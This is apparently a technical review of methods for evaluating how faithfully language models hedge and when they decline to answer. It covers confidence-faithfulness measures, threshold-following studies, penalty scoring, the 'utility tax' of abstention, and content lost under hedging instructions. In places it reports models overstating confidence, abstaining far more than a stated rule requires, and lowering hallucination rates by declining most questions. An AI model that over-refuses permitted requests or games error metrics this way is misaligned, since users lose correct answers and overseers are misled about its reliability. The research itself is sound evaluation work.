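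| Answer | Intrinsic confidence (g) | Confidence of the wording (c) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| "It was probably the town's second bridge." | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| "The engineer may have come from Leeds." | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, only the answer about the engineer passes, so F is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. With a tolerance of 0.3, the answer about the second bridge also passes, and F doubles to 0.67. The measure based on the average gap, described earlier, gives 1 − (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.05) ÷ 3, or 0.78. The model overstated its confidence about the date and understated it about the second bridge, and these errors nearly cancel out in the averages. On average, the wording sounds 68% sure and the model is 67% sure, so an evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that the hedging was almost perfect.

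The tolerance has to suit the number of repeats. Suppose an answer is perfectly faithful because its wording sounds 60% sure and the true intrinsic confidence is 60%. With 20 repeats and a tolerance of 0.1, it would pass only about half the time, because of noise in the estimate. With 100 repeats, it would pass about 95% of the time. The average gap has no cut-off, so it is safer when running many repeats is impractical, although noise still makes the gaps look larger than they are.

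The unconstrained answers should go through the same procedure, because the constraint has taken hold only if the constrained answers do better. It also helps to shuffle the wording scores randomly among the answers and recalculate faithfulness. If the shuffled score is about as good as the real one, the model may be hedging the right amount overall, but it isn't hedging the answers that need it.

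### What happens when models are asked to hedge

Sadi and colleagues provide a baseline, because they told models only to answer accurately and concisely. They put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but the wording separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The raters counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but not "likely", so some of the wrong answers they marked as unhedged may have sounded slightly unsure. Models hedged their wrong answers hardly more often than usual when the missing detail forced them to guess who the question was about.

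Asking a model to hedge helps less than one might hope. Yeh and colleagues compared answers from a plain prompt, answers from a hedging prompt and rewritten answers, using five open models and three sets of questions. To rewrite an answer, they first estimated the model's confidence in it, then corrected that estimate using questions with known answers. They looked up hedges that roughly matched the corrected confidence and gave these to an editing model along with the answer. Their score, faithfulness divergence, rises the more the truth would surprise someone who took the wording at face value.

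For a small Mistral model on multiple-choice questions, the hedging prompt slightly worsened the divergence, from 1.198 to 1.227. Rewriting cut it to between 0.47 and 0.58, depending on how confidence was estimated. The plain prompt specified the option letter alone while the hedging prompt specified a full answer, so format may have affected this comparison. But the results were similar on the other two sets of questions, where the prompts differed only in the instruction to hedge. Divergence on those sets started between 1.27 and 2.27, and the hedging prompt lowered it by no more than 0.13 for any model. Rewriting based on repeated answers lowered it to between 0.46 and 0.50 for every model.

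There were exceptions on the multiple-choice questions. The hedging prompt worked well for Gemma 4 31B, cutting its divergence from 1.047 to 0.577. Two of the three versions of rewriting roughly doubled GPT-OSS-20B's divergence from its starting value of 0.579.

A fall in divergence to about 0.5 shows that a model no longer sounds too sure overall, but not that its hedges are in the right places. If readers agree that an answer sounds p sure, the formula gives roughly (1 − p) ÷ 2p when the answer is right and p ÷ 2(1 − p) when it is wrong, so a wrong answer that sounds 95% sure scores 9.5. The two calibrated models described earlier, one always 60% confident and the other either 90% or 30% confident, both average exactly 0.5, although only the second helps readers find the errors.

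AUROC measures how well a model's wording separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over the five models, the hedging prompt scored between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the questions. The best form of rewriting scored 0.59 to 0.66. Rewriting placed hedges better, but much of its apparent advantage comes from correcting general overconfidence, which it did using known answers that the prompted models didn't have.

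Liu and Cohan found a similar weakness in newer and larger models. They told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use hedges when uncertain, and averaged each model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge. If a model used "probably" and "possibly" for different levels of confidence, the averages for those words should differ clearly. But the averages for different hedges were close together, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged from near 0 to near 1. The ranking of hedges was fairly stable from one set of questions to another, but largely because the rank of "no hedge" was steady. Without that category, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. With models like these, readers probably learn more from whether an answer has a hedge than from which hedge it has.

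Part of the difficulty is choosing words that match the level of confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of numerical predictions and asked them to choose a description from a fixed scale, such as "unlikely" or "virtually certain". The models were generally consistent, but their choices often put the predictions in the wrong order, especially when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the exact summary figures didn't solve the problem. Even a model with perfect access to its own confidence might therefore hedge badly unless someone supplies the vocabulary, as Yeh and colleagues did.

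### Whether models follow a stated threshold

To check an abstention rule, we instead need to test whether the model declines the questions it is least sure of and whether it applies the threshold the rule sets. Two recent papers seem to disagree about this.

Kumaran and colleagues had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave them the same questions with an option to abstain. For GPT-4o, by now an old model, 10 extra points of confidence went with a drop of about 12 points in the chance of abstaining. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject matter did. To test whether confidence was the cause, they steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered furthest towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered furthest towards high confidence. The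 accuracy of its answers changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%, so confidence affected whether Gemma answered even though it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained far more than the rule required. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, where it should have answered. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Because they chose the wording for its effect, the result shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it usually will.

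Moon's small models hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line offering "I abstain" as a reply, and by 5.5 points without that line, when it should have raised the rate. One model made inconsistent decisions on about 40% of the questions, such as declining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one. A model with fixed confidence in its answer could not do that while following the rule. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right, they scored only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

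These results mostly don't conflict. A model could ignore the number in the prompt and use its own cut-off to decline the questions it is least sure of. Its confidence would then drive its abstentions, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but it would fail Moon's test. The papers differ only on whether changing the stated number changes the abstention rate. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models, told them to rate their confidence privately first, offered abstention as a numbered option, and varied the threshold over a much wider range. Size alone may not explain the difference, since Moon also tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their abstention rates rose by at most 4.8 points when abstention was a named option. Putting "75%" in the prompt did not reliably produce a cut-off at 75% in either paper.

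An evaluator should therefore put the same questions to the model at two or more thresholds. Abstention should rise with the threshold, and the model shouldn't answer a question at a high threshold after declining it at a low one. The check should use the exact prompts planned for the experiment. Moon fine-tuned one model to follow thresholds, and at a 75% threshold it answered 1% of questions. With "Keep your reply to a few words" added to the prompt, it answered more than 93%.

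If an experiment needs a precise cut-off, applying it outside the model is better. Moon estimated the chance that each answer was right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer whose corrected estimate fell below a set threshold. On average, 46% of the questions still got an answer at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction may not carry over to other material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another with a threshold of 75%, the result scored worse than never answering.

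### Training with metacognitive feedback

Liu and colleagues trained models to do something like metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking. The model writes an answer and gives each sentence a confidence between 0 and 1. It answers each question several times so that its intrinsic confidence can be estimated from the repeated answers. The training rewards stated confidence that matches this estimate, along with correct answers, calibration and the right format.

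The new element is that the model also predicts F, the share of its confidence scores that are faithful. The accuracy of this prediction is Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)². If the model predicts 0.80 and the actual figure is 0.33, Z is 0.78. When an answer is more faithful than the average for that question, the training multiplies its advantage on faithfulness by 1 + Z, so the model learns most from faithful answers whose faithfulness it predicted accurately. A second model then turns the confidence scores into hedges suited to the audience, using a list of phrases whose strength people had rated.

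Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and tested on ten datasets, including science and mathematics. The table gives average accuracy and faithfulness, with faithfulness measured by a refined version of the equal-weight measure described earlier. In the two rows for reinforcement learning without rewriting, the scoring uses the numbers the model states.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
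|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Specially written prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged examples | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, then rewriting | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The combined method expressed confidence in words most faithfully for both models. It also beat much stronger models given the specially written prompt, GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70). Turning the numbers into words barely reduced faithfulness, which suggests that a model can hedge well if it has a good estimate of its confidence and a list of suitable phrases. The gain from metacognitive feedback depended heavily on the model. It added 0.07 to the score from ordinary reinforcement learning for Llama and 0.32 for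 Qwen, for which ordinary reinforcement learning had been slightly worse than no constraint.

Human annotators also compared, in 120 cases, the final hedged answers with those of the model fine-tuned on hedged examples. Each case included a description of the user, such as a student revising for a general knowledge exam. The annotators preferred the new method's hedges in 98% of comparisons for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context.

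These figures are evidence about style. The rival answers were known for repetitive hedging, and annotators had no unhedged version to choose. The instructions told them to ignore the answers' length and correctness. "Helpful" meant that the hedges would help a user decide what to rely on and what to verify, but the annotators only judged whether this seemed likely. They did not have to use the answers themselves, so a hedge that sounded sensible could win even if it would lead a user to check the wrong fact.

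## Measuring what declining to answer costs

A model that declines every question makes no errors, so a low error rate doesn't show that an abstention rule is any good. The rule also prevents answers that would have been correct. To account for these lost answers, an evaluator has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and then decide how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one.

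### Three counts and several error rates

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and coverage is the share that it attempts. Attempted accuracy is the share of attempts that are correct, so it leaves out the questions the model declined. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for 13 models on 1,000 short factual questions, answered without searching the web. The table gives four of these results as counts. "Declined" includes replies that never committed to an answer.

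| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 436 | 11 | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 54.1% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 173 | 231 | 596 | 42.8% | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 230 | 735 | 35 | 23.8% | 23.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same attempted accuracy, but Gemini gave nearly three times as many right answers. Whether Gemini also had a higher error rate depends on the denominator. Gemini answered 44% of all questions wrong and Claude 16%, but as a share of the questions each attempted, the rates were 44% and 46%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, another test of factual recall, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, and calls the result the hallucination rate. By that definition, Gemini's rate would be 98% and Claude's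 20%.

A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining the questions it can't answer correctly, even if that is most of them. In a ranking that Artificial Analysis published before the latest revision of its test, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined almost all of them.

The last column of the table, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which works out as

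F1 = 2 × right answers ÷ (questions + attempts).

F1 penalizes a model for declining too much, but it hardly discourages guessing. An extra guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain from any guess that is more than 28% likely to be right. GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini also have almost the same F1, although o4-mini gave 504 more wrong answers and only 57 more right ones.

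### A score that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose a score with an explicit penalty. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

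Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when p is greater than t.

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 by mistake; 0.75 ÷ 0.25 is 3.) A model that is 60% sure the bridge opened in 1931 would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 75% confidence it would average 0, and at 90% it would average 0.6. If the evaluator lowers t to 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, and answering at 60% confidence would average 0.2.

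Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm in a general test, because the harm depends on the user and the application. Someone evaluating a model for one purpose can often match them. In the centenary example, celebrating in the wrong year would cost the town £10,000, and if the model declines to answer, the town pays £1,000 for a search of the archives. A right answer saves that £1,000, while a wrong one that the town accepts leaves it £9,000 worse off than if the model had declined. The ratio of that loss to the saving is 9 to 1, which corresponds to t = 0.9.

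Most widely used tests in effect set t at zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, programming and other skills, and found that nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer containing falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much, because a developer whose model learned to decline honestly would gain on those few tests and lose on all the others. They want the established benchmarks to adopt the penalty instead, and repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

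They also want the instructions to state the threshold. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking partly reflects the evaluator's preference, because a high penalty favours cautious models and a low one favours bold models. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. But in Moon's tests, models mostly didn't adjust to the stated number, so a low score could mean either that a model can't tell which of its answers are likely to be right or that it didn't adjust to the threshold.

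The models in the table had no warning of any penalty, but applying one to their answers shows how much the choice of t matters. With t at 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 117 points over the 1,000 questions, Claude Opus 4 would score 29, GPT-5 Mini −58 and o4-mini −505. The last two would score higher by declining every question. With t at 0.75, all four would score below zero.

### The utility tax

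The scoring rule gives the right decision about whether to answer when a model has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right on each question. Real models' estimates are rough, so when they decline questions to avoid errors, they also withhold some correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated this loss, called the utility tax.

They created 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped a good deal (AUROC 0.71). They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from poor discrimination alone. Finally, they raised a cut-off step by step, withholding every answer that scored below it, and plotted the share of questions still answered correctly against the share answered wrongly.

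To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. This loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Both error rates are shares of all the questions, including those the model declined, according to the paper's appendix.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declining | 750 | 250 | 0 | 75% |
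| AUROC 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 88% |
| AUROC 0.85 | about 540 | 50 | about 410 | 92% |
| AUROC 0.95 | at least 713 | 50 | at most 237 | at least 93% |

A "5% error rate" can mean that the model answers 5% of all questions wrongly or that 5% of the answers it gives are wrong, and readers need to know which is meant because the results differ greatly. At an AUROC of 0.71, meeting the first target leaves 410 answers, of which 50 (12%) are wrong. The score distributions in the appendix imply that meeting the second would leave only about 20 of the model's 750 right answers, along with one wrong one.

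Whether the model should decline to answer depends on how harmful errors are. At an AUROC of 0.71, it gives up 390 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about two-thirds. The model would do better to answer every question in casual trivia, but for drug doses it might be right to give up even more right answers to avoid errors.

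Yona and colleagues chose an AUROC of 0.71 because it is typical of published results, which include an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, and a high of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions. Those models are now old. The exact loss also depends on how accurate the model is to begin with and how its confidence is spread, so it can differ between two models with the same AUROC.

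For this reason, Yona and colleagues recommend that evaluators plot the whole curve for their own model. That requires an answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the model would otherwise decline. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence, removes them one at a time starting with the least confident, and records how many right and wrong answers remain at each step. A new method is better only if it keeps more right answers at the same error rate. Making a model decline more often also reduces the number of hallucinations a developer reports, but it only moves the model along the old curve.

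### How current models trade coverage against errors

Yona and colleagues plotted models' results on SimpleQA Verified and found that most models answered nearly everything and made many errors. The few that made fewer errors declined often and gave fewer right answers, and no model came close to scoring high on both accuracy and attempted accuracy. The researchers argue that models have got better at such questions mostly by storing more facts, and have improved little at identifying which facts they lack. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a large gain in accuracy on these questions, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

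Newer results on the same questions reveal little about how models behave when they are free to decline, because one of the main sources now discourages declining. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has told models taking *SimpleQA Verified* that there is no penalty for being wrong and asked for their best guess. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Among the models that Epoch AI retested, the new wording cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. The change does make it easier to compare what models know.

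An evaluator can use the same method to measure directly what is lost when a model declines, by asking every question twice, once letting the model decline and once telling it to guess. Suppose a model declines 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 45 of those 300 right when told to guess. Declining lost 45 right answers and prevented 255 wrong ones. Only 15% of the withheld answers were right, so declining was sensible at any threshold above 0.15. If 200 of the 300 guesses had been right, the model would have been far too cautious for most purposes.

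*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name that penalizes wrong guesses but still lets models decline to answer. Its questions come from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with the confidence threshold t set to 0.5. Artificial Analysis noted that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test came out in November 2025.

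Scores have risen a lot since then. On version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the top net score, 67. The model answered 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is still more than 50%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, which were only about 21% of the total.

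Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Neither is among the top three on net score, so neither can have got more than about 66% of the questions right. If Argon got 60% right, for example, it would have got fewer than 2% wrong and declined almost all the rest. Fable would then beat it by 67 to 58 on the published score, but Argon would win by 55 to 43 with t at 0.75, where each error loses 3 points.

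One pair of results looks like evidence against a steep utility tax. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with 56% right and a net score of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 55% right and a net score of 33. Wrong answers fell from about 40% to about 22%, while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have lost roughly a sixth of its right answers to make the same proportional cut in errors. Google may have improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Or the newer model may have known more, which made up for the right answers it lost by declining. Confidence scores for every answer, or a second run with instructions to guess, could show which explanation is correct.

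A model's abstention rate can also vary between benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the bare questions in SimpleQA Verified, but about 23% of its replies on AA-Omniscience were neither right nor wrong.

### Can models get better at telling right from wrong?

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two ways of improving abstention with the small open model Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. They used a rescaled form of the penalty rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

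As a baseline, they asked the original model whether each of its answers was true and took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They calibrated this confidence on 500 questions with known answers, then released only the answers above the threshold. For the selector, they trained an adapted copy of the model on 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and calibrated it on the same 500 questions.

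The selector did much better on 2,000 new trivia questions from TriviaQA. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, both methods released about 4.5 wrong answers, but the selector released 26 right ones and the baseline 16, which is the kind of improvement Yona and colleagues ask for. The AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.852.

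The selector still withheld more than 40% of the right answers the model had available, judging by an uncalibrated version of the baseline, which released about 46 right answers and 25 wrong ones per 100 questions. The improvement also carried over poorly to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. There the selector again separated right answers from wrong ones better than the baseline, but 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored slightly worse than a model that always declines. Moon's filter had the same problem.

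The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues tried four variants, with three training runs each, and the differences between variants changed direction from run to run. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points in the two variants they checked. Part of the difficulty is how the reward is calculated. Training compares several replies to the same question, and if all of them are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount without changing the comparison. The threshold therefore affects what the model learns only on questions where some of its replies are abstentions.

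The main results counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer, so some correct answers were marked wrong. A reviewer who checked 150 responses with the help of ChatGPT found 40 such cases. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of case, so it doesn't give the overall rate of these mistakes. Correcting these labels hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

The selector's success is relevant to an objection that Yona and colleagues discuss. Some researchers think that models internally represent whether a statement is true, and that current methods fail to detect this. They train probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. If better probes could raise the AUROC to 0.95, the utility tax would almost disappear, and there would be much less reason to prefer hedging to declining.

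Yona and colleagues welcome this research but doubt that it will get that far. Probes trained on one kind of question often fail on another, and models give some wrong answers with high internal confidence, so the model may contain no signal that those answers are false. They also point to an experiment that trained models to report deliberate rule-breaking but did not get them to report factual errors. Terven and colleagues' selector gives some support to both sides. Training drew out information about correctness that the model's self-assessment had missed, as the optimists would predict. But the result was still at the top of the range that Yona and colleagues consider inadequate, and it didn't make answering worthwhile on the second set of questions.

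### Whether hedging avoids the tax

Yona and colleagues think the solution is to count only confident errors as hallucinations. They treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the reader can test. A model can then give all its answers without loss, as long as it hedges the doubtful ones.

Suppose the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 states the 410 answers above its cut-off without hedging and hedges the other 590 instead of declining. Of the hedged answers, 390 are right and 200 are wrong. By the new definition, the model has only 50 hallucinations, and it still gives all 750 right answers.

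The benefit of hedging depends on what readers do with the hedged answers. If they ignore the hedges, they get 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, the same as with no constraint. If they disregard every hedged answer, they are left with 360 right and 50 wrong, and lose as many right answers as they would if the model had declined those questions. If they look up every hedged answer and always find the truth, they have 950 right and 50 wrong. But they could have looked up the same 590 questions if the model had declined them, so in that case hedging only saves them some effort. Checking whether a bridge opened in 1931, for example, is usually quicker than finding the year without a suggested answer.

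The better argument for hedging is that readers differ in how likely an answer must be to be right before they can use it. About 66% of the hedged answers are right, which is good enough for a friendly argument but not for a commemorative plaque. A model that declines to answer imposes one threshold on every reader, whereas hedging lets readers apply their own, provided that they read the hedge roughly as intended and act on it. Experiments with readers have to test whether they do, and whether people who get no answer look for one elsewhere or give up.

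Hedging doesn't improve discrimination either. The 50 wrong answers above the cut-off still sound certain, and readers still have to treat 390 right answers as doubtful. The calculation also assumes that hedges reflect the model's confidence, but current models have low faithfulness scores, so there is little reason to expect this without special training or rewriting.

An evaluator should therefore be careful with a count of confident errors. In the example, that count falls from 250 to 50 even if every reader ignores the hedges. A fairer comparison would show readers answers to the same questions from three versions of the model: one that answers everything flatly, one that declines below a cut-off, and one that hedges below the same cut-off. The evaluator would then score what the readers believe. Automatic graders can't replace this step, because they often treat a hedged answer as an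 ordinary attempt and a vague one as an abstention.

### Testing for damage on other tasks

Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to decline obscure questions often also makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with reasoning, programming and creative writing. They recommend testing the constrained model on a range of these tasks and counting any loss of helpfulness as a drawback of the constraint.

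Small losses on common tasks can outweigh large gains on rare ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 requests a day, 500 of them about obscure facts, and an abstention rule prevents wrong answers to 100 of those 500. If the rule also makes the chatbot decline 2% of the other 9,500 requests, which it would have handled well, users lose 190 good answers a day. A test of only obscure questions would show the 100 errors avoided but not the 190 answers lost.

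## Measuring what a hedging instruction removes from an answer

Yona and colleagues argue for hedging on the assumption that a model told to hedge gives the same answers as before and marks the doubtful ones. In practice the model writes a new answer, which may leave things out. An answer that gives one date contains little that could be left out, but an explanation of how vaccines work might contain a dozen facts and examples, and the hedged version might contain only six.

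### The cost of one hedging instruction

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction on 40 prompts that call for long answers, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered each prompt with and without the instruction. GPT-4o then read the two answers side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness and usefulness.

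The instruction tells the model to "avoid making definitive or absolute claims" and to use words such as "may" and "might" "instead of stating facts directly". It sets no limit on length or depth.

The average comprehensiveness rating fell by 26.4% for Llama and 26.8% for Qwen. GPT-4o rated the unconstrained answer as more comprehensive in 95% of the comparisons for Llama (38 of 40) and in all 40 for Qwen. Results this one-sided are very unlikely to be chance, even with only 40 prompts. The percentage fall doesn't measure how much content was lost, because the rating scale has no fixed relation to the number of facts in an answer. GPT-4o gave these models' unconstrained answers about 9 out of 10 in other comparisons, so the fall is roughly 2.4 points. The usefulness ratings add little evidence, because in the paper's main comparisons they rose and fell almost exactly with comprehensiveness.

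The instruction also requires the model to hedge all claims equally, even those it is certain of, so the result may not apply to an instruction to hedge in proportion to confidence. The paper doesn't report how much the models hedged, although it reports how often they followed its other instructions.

### Hedging compared with other restrictions

Most of the paper is about odder restrictions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The table compares hedging with some of these bans and three other instructions a business might use. GPT-4o judged every comparison, and each row covers 40 prompts. "Wins" is the share of comparisons in which the unconstrained answer got the higher comprehensiveness rating.

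| Added instruction | Llama: change in rating | Llama: wins | Qwen: change in rating | Qwen: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | −26.4% | 95% | −26.8% | 100% |
| No commas | −31.0% | 100% | −71.0% | 100% |
| No "the" | −24.2% | 98% | −50.7% | 100% |
| No bullet points or lists | −16.8% | 88% | −18.4% | 98% |
| Professional tone | −12.6% | 82% | −20.2% | 98% |
| No greeting or opening pleasantry | −17.6% | 92% | −40.4% | 100% |
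| Plain language | −33.1% | 100% | −50.1% | 100% |

Banning the word "the" harmed Llama's answers about as much as the hedging instruction did, and harmed Qwen's nearly twice as much. The loss under the hedging instruction may therefore come from adding any restriction. Hedging itself may still have had some effect on Llama's answers, since it harmed them more than a professional tone or a ban on greetings did. For Qwen, however, the ban on greetings did considerably more harm than hedging, and cut the average answer from 448 words to 113. Comparing hedged answers only with unconstrained ones can't show whether the loss comes from hedging or from restrictions in general, so a study also needs a placebo instruction unrelated to certainty.

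Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think instruction tuning teaches models to write full answers in a few set forms, with headings, lists and confident statements. When an instruction disrupts the form, the model gives a short summary instead. Banning commas, for example, cut Llama's answers by 57%. On a standard set of 80 questions, bans did not harm Llama's mathematics answers, which were already short. An evaluator who tests hedging only on questions like the one about the bridge could therefore miss the problem.

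The evidence for this explanation consists of several diagnostic tests and ratings by people. All of it comes from the bans on words, punctuation and lists, and none from the hedging instruction, but an evaluator can apply the same tests to hedging.

### Counting the claims that survive

The first test is the claim count described earlier. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list the claims in the unconstrained answers and look for them in the constrained ones, for eight prompts, eight bans and three models (the third was Mistral 7B). On average, the constrained answers kept 49.8% of the claims and 49.0% of the length, so the bans evidently removed more than padding.

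But even an unconstrained model wouldn't score 100% on this test, because it would choose somewhat different details each time it answered the same question. Mistral's answers under the ban on bullet points were slightly longer than its unconstrained answers, and across all 40 prompts GPT-4o rated them only 2.8% less comprehensive, yet they kept just 59% of the original claims. This suggests that an answer can lose many of the original claims and still be about as full, so a survival rate of 49.8% is less worrying than it seems.

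Measuring the effect of a hedging instruction also requires a control, which is a second answer written without the instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this kind of control to test techniques for running models more cheaply. The unmodified model answers every prompt twice, and the judge scores both answers. The true average difference between the two sets of scores is zero, so a clear difference would reveal a fault in the scoring. The spread of the differences shows how noisy the measurement is.

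The same control works for claims. Suppose an unconstrained answer makes 12 claims. On average, a second unconstrained answer repeats 8 of them and a hedged answer repeats 6. The hedged answer's survival rate is 50%, but only 2 of the 6 missing claims are due to the instruction, because the other 4 would probably have been missing without it.

Counting from one unconstrained answer also gives no credit for anything the constrained answer adds. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the list of facts from somewhere else. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) draws its claims from a collection of outside texts and scores an answer as

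covered claims ÷ (covered claims + missing claims).

*Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list from documents retrieved for the question and separately checks how many of the answer's claims the evidence supports. Either method can score hedged and unhedged answers against the same list.

When the restriction is a hedging rule, a hedged claim should normally count as kept. Otherwise every hedge will count as a deletion.

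### Writing freely, then rewriting

A short answer could mean that the model cannot write a full one under the restriction, or only that it does not. To find out which, the evaluator lets the model answer freely, then asks it to rewrite that answer under the restriction.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used ten prompts, with bans on commas and on "the", to compare answers written under a ban with unconstrained answers rewritten to obey it. Qwen's unconstrained explanation of vaccines was 402 words long. When the ban on "the" came with the question, Qwen wrote 55 words. When it rewrote its first answer under the same ban, it wrote 323 words and kept all seven numbered steps. On average, the rewrites kept 96% of the original length for Llama, 91% for Mistral and 59% for Qwen. Qwen's rewrites lost much more length under the comma ban, keeping only 40%.

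They conclude that the short answers result from a failure of planning. Their evidence is that probes trained on the model's activations before it wrote the first word explained 51–93% of the variation in answer length. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts included versions with and without a ban, and the bans changed answer length so much that a probe that merely detected a ban would predict length well.

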